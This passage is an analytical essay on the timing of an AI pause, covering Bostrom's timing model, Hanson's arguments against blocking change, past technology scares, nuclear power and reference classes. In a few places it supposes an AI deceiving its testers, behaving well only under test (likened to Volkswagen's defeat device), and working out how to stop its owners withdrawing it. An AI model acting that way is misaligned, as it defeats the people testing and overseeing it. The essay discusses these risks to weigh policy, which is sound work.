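| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. They are short when it is very fast, because it finishes early, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

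Bostrom then added other considerations, and some of the recommended waits changed a great deal. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, in the basic model people should launch at once. If they care 3% less about each later year, they should wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should again launch at once, and if they are also somewhat averse to gambling with their lives, they should wait about four years. One reader of the paper said the results ranged from zero to nearly a thousand years and didn't know what to conclude from them.

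Bostrom's model also overstates the deaths from a short delay by a factor of more than three. Its constant death rate of 1/40 a year implies about 200 million deaths next year. The real number, at 170,000 a day, is about 62 million, or 0.76% of the population, because most people alive today are not old. With the real rate in the same formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about eleven years, or slightly less because today's population will grow older. For short delays, multiplying daily deaths by the number of days is a better guide than Bostrom's model.

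### A pause at the end

Bostrom's most useful idea is the distinction between pausing before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) and pausing after a laboratory has built it but before it is widely used. During the later pause, safety researchers could study the real system, and perhaps get its help, instead of guessing what it will be like. He assumed that this work would cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year.

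On those assumptions, a 1.3-year pause after the system exists halves the risk. If research before then cuts the risk by 5% a year, an equally long pause at that stage cuts it by only about 6%. So if AGI is five years away, the best pause once it arrives is about nine months if the risk is now 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

More can use the first half of that advice against the 2023 letter, whose proposed pause came years too early by this reasoning. But the second half supports a pause at least as long as the letter's, at a time when companies would be most eager to launch. Bostrom's rates of progress are also guesses. If the finished system could deceive its testers, studying it might reduce the risk much more slowly than he assumed.

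He preferred that the leading developer use its lead to take precautions, because such a pause ends on its own when a rival catches up. But he judged that current leads are a few months at most, so a year-long pause would need an agreement. He thought a well-enforced international ban like the one Yudkowsky proposes would keep the work from moving to military laboratories, but might become permanent or lead towards a global tyranny. He also warned that if people pause too early and nothing happens, they will be less willing to pause when it matters. He wrote that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

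All these models leave out future people. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) had asked what would be best for humanity as a whole, weighing the risk of launching against the other dangers that build up while people wait. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept more. If humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait about 29 years and launch when the risk is below 1%. With the same AI risk, the wait in Bostrom's basic model is eight months and the risk at launch is nearly 19%.

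### What the critics said

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had learned much of what he thinks about AI risk from Bostrom, found the paper shocking. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objected that the paper counts only people alive now and, for the most part, only their well-being. He thought an average person would not accept a 20% or even a 1% risk of AI killing everyone in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. He wanted a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence, and complained that Bostrom never mentions consent.

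Patients normally have to consent to surgery, so Bostrom's own comparison supports this objection. But a pause also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including patients who might die waiting for a cure. Requiring consent for the launch but not for the pause puts the burden of proof on the developer, which More's first rule forbids. Still, there is a good reason to treat the two differently, because the launch might kill everyone, while the pause can be reversed.

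In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly argued that a count of healthy years leaves out people's desire for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Another reader argued that, under the go/no-go model, people in the year 1400 with 30 years left to live should have accepted a 97% risk of extinction for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, even though nobody alive today would be glad they had taken that gamble.

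Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view all things considered. He thinks that it deserves some weight alongside other views and that governments already spend far more on the living than on future generations. His critic answered that caring less about future people is different from not minding if there are none. The critic's argument is stronger, since hardly anyone would be indifferent to extinction just because everyone now alive could first live out a happy life.

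Other readers raised outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. In the simple model, if a tenth of failed launches led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the 97% limit would fall only to about 88%. But people who dread such an outcome more than they want a long life would set the limit far lower.

### Treating ageing without superintelligence

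One commenter asked why Bostrom had modelled safety research in such detail but had not estimated the chance that ordinary medicine would defeat ageing in the next few decades. Bostrom had considered what would happen if it did, and wrote that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90%, they could wait 50 years for a safer AI and lose less than they would now lose by waiting ten. He agreed in the comments that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but thought it had been slow so far.

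David Wood's mouse experiments are meant to speed up medical progress. He thinks medicine needs experimental data more than it needs a cleverer AI. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that researchers had collected over five decades. Wood wants similar data on the effects of repairing several kinds of bodily damage at once.

The experiments he wants to fund use ordinary mice aged 18 months, which normally live to about 30 months. The goal is to at least double their remaining lifespan, roughly as if treatment at 50 let people live to 110 instead of 80. A first trial combined four treatments between 2023 and 2025. According to Wood, their effects added up but fell short of the goal. The second will combine eight, including the removal of worn-out cells and the partial reprogramming of others to a younger state. His foundation is raising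 money for this work, which is a reason to discount his optimism somewhat.

Even in More's illustrative timetable, ageing does not end soon. He hopes that by 2040 widely available treatments will make people biologically ten years younger. An adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years, so if everyone received these treatments, deaths from ageing might fall by more than half. A ten-year pause that started then would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1.9 percentage points instead of 4.5. That would noticeably weaken his argument for hurrying, even if the treatments never improved further.

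The research might not slow the laboratories much because, as Wood admits, profit, prestige and competition between countries also drive them. He presents the research as an addition to AI regulation and selective pauses. Max More could support it without giving up anything he has argued for since the 1980s.

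## Past technology scares as evidence against AI alarm, 2023 to 2026

Every calculation about a pause depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone, which nobody can measure directly. Some critics look instead at what became of earlier alarms. They accuse people who fear AI of catastrophism, which means treating the worst outcome as the likely one out of habit or fear rather than evidence. The charge contains two arguments. The first is that past predictions of disaster failed, so this one probably will too. The second is that past restrictions on technology did lasting damage, so a pause probably would too. The two need different evidence, and either could be right even if the other is wrong.

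### Prophecies that failed

Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of *Reason*, made the argument about forecasts in its simplest form in the magazine's July 2023 issue. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey 2023) answered the pause letter with four old predictions. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear weapons. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, expected three quarters of all animal species to be extinct before 2000. In 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, with war, starvation and possibly human extinction to follow. None of this happened, so Bailey thinks people should be skeptical of fears about AI.

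Bailey is an ally of the Extropian veterans rather than one of them. He contributed a chapter in favour of human enhancement to More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader*, and More draws heavily on Bailey's 1993 book *Eco-Scam*.

His list is weaker evidence than it looks. Ehrlich and Ripley did not predict human extinction. Russell thought it likely, but he gave survival one chance in four, so survival doesn't refute him. Someone in 1963 who was evenly split between Russell's estimate and an optimist's 99% chance of survival should have lowered their confidence in Russell's estimate from 50% to about 20% by 2000, because 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.99) ≈ 0.20. That is a large drop, but it leaves a fair chance that Russell had the odds right and humanity was lucky.

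In April 2024, More's *Limits of Limits to Growth* examined one failed forecast much more closely, though it concerned natural resources, not AI. The forecast came from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that sold millions of copies. The report used a computer model, World3, to trace population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. In the standard run, industry grows until resources become scarce. Output then falls, food and medical services fail, and the death rate rises. Doubling the resources still leads to collapse. The modellers got a stable world only by holding population and investment steady and cutting resource use sharply.

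More thinks the modellers built this conclusion into their assumptions. They let population, capital and pollution grow exponentially, but technology improve only in occasional steps, if at all. Dennis Meadows, who led the project, estimated that aluminium would run out in 49 years, although it is the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust. He had counted only known reserves, which grow when companies look for more. Two mathematicians later found that changing three of the model's parameters by 10% each in 1975 eliminated the population collapse.

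One reader accused More of ignoring the stable runs and the later studies that support the model. This is mostly unfair, since More describes the stable runs and discusses a 2020 update that found that two of the scenarios matched the data well. But he is too quick to treat the whole forecast as refuted. The standard run puts the collapse before 2100, so the lack of a collapse by 2024 is weak evidence against it. The trends are better evidence for his view, because the standard run had food per person already falling by the 2020s, while actual food per person has risen.

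That September, More published "Peak Stuff", an essay against the common belief that economic growth requires using more resources. The best-known figures on this come from Andrew McAfee of MIT; More had cited his book in April. According to strategy+business' *Pessimism dematerialized*, McAfee found that American consumption of steel had fallen by 15%, aluminium by 32% and copper by 40% while the economy kept growing. His data for the rest of the world were incomplete. Worldwide, people now extract roughly three times as much material each year as in 1970. The world has not run out of resources, as the pessimists expected, but it has not yet managed to grow while using less. Peak oil followed a similar course. According to MIT Sloan, fracking made a peak that had seemed close look much less of a problem, though still inevitable.

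The resource forecasts failed because rising prices lead people to respond to scarcity long before a resource runs out. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of people can make money by finding more, using less or inventing a substitute. People would correct AI's faults in the same way only if those faults showed up early, so the failure of *The Limits to Growth* is weak evidence about AI unless we already know whether they will.

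More compared the report's defenders to Harold Camping, a Californian preacher who repeatedly changed his date for Judgment Day between 1994 and 2011. People outside More's circle now often make the same comparison, including about AI. In *The Doom Franchise*, Ben Recht (2026) described people who expect AI to kill everyone as a millenarian cult that has learned to use charts. He thinks their forecasts resemble World3 because both extend an exponential curve and give an old fear an "illusory objectivity". He is right that a chart can make a guess look like a measurement. But Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every few months also extrapolates from a short series, and few people call him a cultist for it.

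False alarms can do harm. Defant (2026), in *A Skeptic's Guide to Environmental Alarmism*, recalls that in 1967 William and Paul Paddock predicted mass famine by 1975, said nothing could prevent it, and suggested that food aid should bypass some countries. Governments that took this advice would have let people starve because of a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

### What fifty false alarms are worth

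The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple rule for estimating the chance of something from its record. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Fifty technology scares without an extinction give a 1/52 chance, or about 1.9%, that the next one will end in extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, that amounts to nearly 160 million expected deaths. If the 0.22-percentage-point threshold for a six-month pause is right, the pause would have to remove only about a ninth of this risk to save more living people than it killed.

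Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* also reports Hanson's own figure, which is below 1%. That figure covers only a fast takeoff, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A record of fifty harmless scares would not by itself justify so much confidence, and Hanson also relies on his specific objections to a fast takeoff.

Laplace's rule is crude. It assumes that every possible rate of extinction, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely, which is far too pessimistic for a scare about coffee. The result also depends on which scares one counts. With 500 scares, it falls to 0.2%. If only five past dangers were ever serious candidates for killing everyone, it rises to 14%. The 1.9% figure is therefore not a sound estimate of the risk from AI, but it is useful against people who think a long run of false alarms brings the risk close to zero.

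Another problem with the record is that no survivors can find their own extinction in it. If two groups of 1,000 planets went through fifty scares per planet, and each scare had a 2% chance of being fatal in the first group and a 0.01% chance in the second, about 364 planets in the first group and 995 in the second would survive them all. Historians on every surviving planet would find fifty scares and no extinctions. Survival may still be some evidence of safety, since more of the second group survive, but philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own survival when they could not have observed anything else.

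Near misses are more informative because people survive to report them. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) points out that on at least two occasions one man's decision stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange, and he names the Soviet officers Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. He also describes Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because a form of lithium they thought inert took part in the reaction. Some years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that a thermonuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, but Castle Bravo shows that very good physicists could be badly wrong about a similar bomb. A list of failed prophecies would leave out these events and record the whole period as a false alarm.

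Past cases are best used as a starting point. Someone might decide from history that the odds of AI killing everyone are 1 to 100, and then look at evidence about AI in particular. If that evidence is ten times as likely to appear in a world where AI is deadly as in a world where it isn't, the odds become

(1/100) × 10 = 1/10

which is a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. If other evidence, such as years of models behaving well in ordinary use, is half as likely in the deadly world, the odds fall to 1 to 20, or a little under 5%. People disagree a great deal about these multipliers. A model that breaks into a server without instructions might strike one person as strong evidence of danger and another as an ordinary software fault. But that disagreement is about AI, and no number of stories about famine forecasts will settle it.

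### Warnings that were right

In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), an essay recorded by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, the blogger Scott Alexander answered people who argued that coffee had once caused alarm and turned out to be harmless, so AI would too. Alexander replied that people had worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He said that anyone arguing from false alarms has to show that they are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubted that anyone had.

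He then noticed that his own side argues in much the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to tell how Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The story is a good warning against certainty, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is possible, just as the coffee story doesn't show that AI is safe.

Leaded petrol is a particularly awkward case for critics of precaution. In 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died after going mad from the lead compound that stops engines knocking. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while the US Surgeon General appointed a committee of experts. Seven months later the experts reported finding no good grounds for a ban, although they wanted longer studies. Sales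 resumed, and the industry paid for most of the research over the next few decades. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Asbestos took even longer to ban. British factory inspectors reported its effects on workers' lungs in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last kind until 1999. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year. Nielsen says that critics of such products got little attention because the benefits seemed too large and the harms too easy to dispute.

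These cases count against the claim that warnings about technology are usually wrong, though neither product came close to killing everyone. They also support part of More's argument, since people eventually saw the damage and corrected it. But that took a century, and both products stayed the same while people studied them, whereas AI companies replace their products several times a year.

Some past warnings look like false alarms only because people acted on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. Production has since fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the hole to close around 2066.

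The ozone treaty also counts against the argument about policy, because it was a worldwide restriction that did little lasting damage. It needed no world government. Members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. But only a few dozen companies made the chemicals, and the largest could sell substitutes. No known substitute for advanced AI offers most of its benefits without the danger, unless narrow tools turn out to be good enough.

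The famine forecasts also failed partly because people acted to prevent the disaster. Plant breeders developed wheat and rice with much higher yields, and More would prefer that kind of invention to prohibitions like those in the ozone treaty. Someone who takes both cases seriously would want safety research and some limits on what companies may build.

### Nuclear power

Hanson and More both cite nuclear power as an example of a technology that fear held back. The safety figures support them. Coal causes about 25 deaths, nearly all from air pollution, for every terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Nuclear power causes about 0.03, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths since 1971 and caused about 4,900. If the world had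 built twice as many reactors in place of coal plants, it might have prevented a similar number of additional deaths.

Closing reactors has also led to deaths. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors, and it closed the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They first estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Their published study put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from such deaths. In Japan, Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that higher electricity prices after the shutdown led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 deaths by 2014. The Japanese government attributes one death to radiation from the accident, while officials in Fukushima attribute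 more than 2,000 to the strain of evacuation and displacement.

It is harder to say how much of this was the fault of regulators. American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, many of them in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and borrowing became expensive. Then in 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The accident caused no known deaths, but regulators demanded changes even to half-built plants, and every month of delay added interest. American rules also require operators to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", so a plant already well within the legal limit may still have to spend money on reducing doses further.

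Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT found in 2020 that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, contributed over half of the rise in reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled by 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this. Some of the extra supervision was itself a response to regulation, so the two causes are hard to separate. Poor management also raised costs. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia came seven years late and cost about $35 billion (about $16,000 per kilowatt of capacity) instead of $14 billion. South Korea, which also has a nuclear regulator, built reactors for a fraction of that cost by repeating the same designs.

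Excessive caution about nuclear power has probably killed a great many people, though bad luck and bad management also contributed. This is a strong reason to count the harm that restrictions cause, as the proactionary principle requires. But it is a poor guide to how cautious people should be about AI, because even the worst reactor accident can't kill everyone. Regulators who prevented a few thousand deaths but caused hundreds of thousands did more harm than good, but restrictions that caused as many deaths would be well justified if they prevented a real chance of eight billion.

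People probably restricted nuclear power too much, but hardly anyone wants to lift the controls on enriched uranium and plutonium, and it would be mad to do so. Nielsen quotes Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, who said there was a way to make a bomb that was so simple he didn't want to describe it. Amateurs have since worked out plausible designs, but they lack the enriched uranium or plutonium, which a small group of countries still controls fairly well.

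### "This Time Is Always Different"

In mid-2026 Hanson combined both arguments in a short blog post, *This time is always different*. People were again debating a pause. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI.

Hanson notes that the last few centuries saw many huge changes, most of them unprecedented by some measure. The people who raised the alarm about a change had usually welcomed earlier ones, and they justified their new fear by describing how it might cause huge losses. Hanson accepts that each change probably did carry such a risk. But opponents often blocked a change in some large region for a time, and on average the region did badly as a result. He calls this the main reason to be wary of blocking. He would resist a particular change only if he had concrete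 reasons to expect it to be unusually bad compared with this record.

He admits that he now thinks the world is going wrong because culture is changing too much. But he sees little prospect of slowing change in general, and little point in blocking a few changes at random. He repeats his view that AIs are our descendants and will inherit some respect for their ancestors from our texts. He grants that they might kill us but says this is "hardly something to expect".

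He then goes through the differences that people cite to show that AI is a special case.

| Claimed difference | Hanson's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs will merge into a single agent | He disagrees |
| AIs are a new alien species | He disagrees |
| The change is beyond forecasting | He disagrees |
| People will lose their jobs | They should have insurance |
| AIs will have more intelligence and power, and might lie | Not enough to put AI in a different class |
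| The change is faster and affects more of society | Not enough to put AI in a different class |
| AIs have different brains and no DNA | Not enough to put AI in a different class |

He would also use liability law to modestly discourage the worst scenarios. On the pause, he writes that people have blocked big changes and later given way under outside pressure, but nobody has seen a committee hold up a change until it looked good and then allow it. Committees with that power have usually just kept blocking. A committee that could pause AI everywhere would need frighteningly large powers, and people would learn little during the pause because most of what they know about AI comes from using it.

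Hanson is right that big changes are normally unprecedented in some respect. But some of the differences in his table matter more than others. An AI's lack of DNA is not evidence about whether it is dangerous. Its ability to lie matters much more, because people corrected earlier technologies, such as railways, by watching what went wrong, and those technologies could not deliberately hide their faults. Greater intelligence could also make correction harder, because an AI could work out how to stop its owners from withdrawing it, which no earlier technology could do.

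Hanson's claim about committees is too strong. Drug regulators hold back every new medicine until it looks good to them, but they approve dozens each year. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in the 1970s and resumed them under rules. The committee on leaded petrol was too permissive and let sales resume within a year. Hanson could answer that these were smaller changes than AI, and that none of these bodies governed the whole world. That is true, but it means there is hardly any record, good or bad, of global pauses on large technologies.

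His readers made several objections. One asked which big changes anyone had blocked indefinitely. A reply, apparently from Hanson, gave nuclear energy as the classic example. The reader answered with a list of operating reactors, including 94 in the United States and 57 in France, and Hanson said that the potential had been vastly larger. The reader replied that this is true of most technologies, since trains, antibiotics and computers could also have spread faster. The reader is right that nuclear energy was not blocked, since France has got most of its electricity from reactors for decades. But a technology can lose most of its value without disappearing, and if regulators merely slowed the replacement of coal, the delay still caused deaths.

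Another reader observed that Hanson's evidence comes from regions that blocked something while others went ahead. In a global pause, nobody would go ahead and show what the world loses by waiting. The regional record may also understate the losses from a global pause, because a region that bans a technology can later copy what its neighbours have developed, and a paused world could not. But the record also leaves out the main possible benefit of a global pause. If a disaster would kill everyone, a ban in one region protects nobody, and only a global ban could help.

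A third reader thought the record was biased, because opponents of a change often win when they are right, and the change never happens. Hanson's comparison between regions partly addresses this bias, because it covers changes that went ahead somewhere, but it can't include changes that everybody rejected. For example, in 1950 Szilard proposed, as a warning, a cobalt bomb meant to make the world uninhabitable, and as far as anyone knows no country has built one. This is presumably a success for caution, but there is no region where the alternative happened to compare it with.

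Some of Hanson's reassurance is modest. A reader argued that the history of evolution is full of descendants and relatives displacing those who came before, so people should expect AIs to kill their ancestors. Hanson replied that expecting an event means giving it a chance above 50%. By that standard, someone could put the chance of extinction at 30% and still not expect it.

### Whether a pause would end

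A short AI pause is more dangerous than it looks if blocks on technology usually become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* uses Germany as its example. In March 2011 the German government announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest reactors, and none of them ever ran again. Governments could extend an AI pause in the same way, through successive reviews.

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* also takes the possibility of a long block seriously but rejects the idea that it would require a worldwide police state. It predicts that regulation would stifle one field while the rest of society carries on. This is roughly what happened to nuclear power in America, and it creates a difficulty for Hanson. If ordinary regulation can hold back a technology for decades, a pause doesn't need frightening powers, and if only such powers would work, an accidental permanent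 ban is much less likely. Stopping AI might take more force than stopping reactors did, since chips are easier to hide, but then ordinary inertia wouldn't keep it stopped.

At the end of 2026, people still disagreed about whether a pause in AI would become permanent. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thought a stopped AI effort was unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compared the worry to someone on fire who won't let you put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argued that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it. Three weeks later wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever*, argued the opposite, saying that AI advances quickly because investment keeps growing, and that investors who lose their nerve in a pause may not come back. Progress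 would then depend on slowly improving chips.

Each of them can draw some support from nuclear power. For more than thirty years, American utilities started no new reactor that they went on to finish. Yet in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, largely to run its data centres. Interest returned once the technology was valuable enough, but most people now hoping for a cure for ageing would die before a delay that long ended.

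### Who chooses the comparison

Conclusions about a new case often depend on its reference class, the set of past cases people compare it with. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* puts AI among the major technologies and compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. It says such technologies have always destroyed the world as people knew it and created a new one. But most of the weavers whose world the power loom destroyed survived the change, so this reference class does not include the outcome in dispute, human extinction.

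A pessimist can choose historical comparisons just as freely. As modern humans spread across the Earth, every other human species disappeared, along with many of the largest animals, which is a grim precedent for more capable minds arriving among less capable ones. But the comparison is imperfect, because people can design AI systems, test them and decide how many to make, and the Neanderthals could do none of this with modern humans.

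The insecticide DDT appears on both lists. More says the campaign against it caused massive death, while Nielsen lists it with asbestos and leaded petrol as a product that hurt people because nobody listened to the critics. Each is partly right, since DDT saved many people from malaria but also seriously damaged wildlife. More's version is the more exaggerated, because America's 1972 ban was mainly about farming and an international treaty still allows DDT against mosquitoes.

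Another approach is to judge forecasters by their past predictions about AI. Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, contrasts experts who kept predicting that AI would stop improving with a small group whose wild forecasts kept coming true. Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, gives the detailed example of the psychologist Steven Pinker, who in 2022 doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do this easily, and an OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

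Past forecasts about AI are a better comparison than scares about coffee and famine, because they at least concern the right technology. But the successful ones were about what AI would be able to do, and the prediction that a superintelligence would kill everyone hasn't yet been tested. Bregman's contrast also doesn't fit the veterans very well, since Hanson and More never called AI a hoax.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* complains that there seem to be no rules for choosing a trend, and the same complaint applies to choosing a reference class. One sensible rule is to break the question into parts and choose a class for each. Electrification is a reasonable guide to how fast hospitals will adopt AI, and Germany's moratorium has some bearing on how long a pause might last. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a fairly close precedent for whether testers would catch a system that behaves well only under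 test. Their software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. Researchers discovered this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, after the software had been in use for about six years and installed in about 11 million cars.
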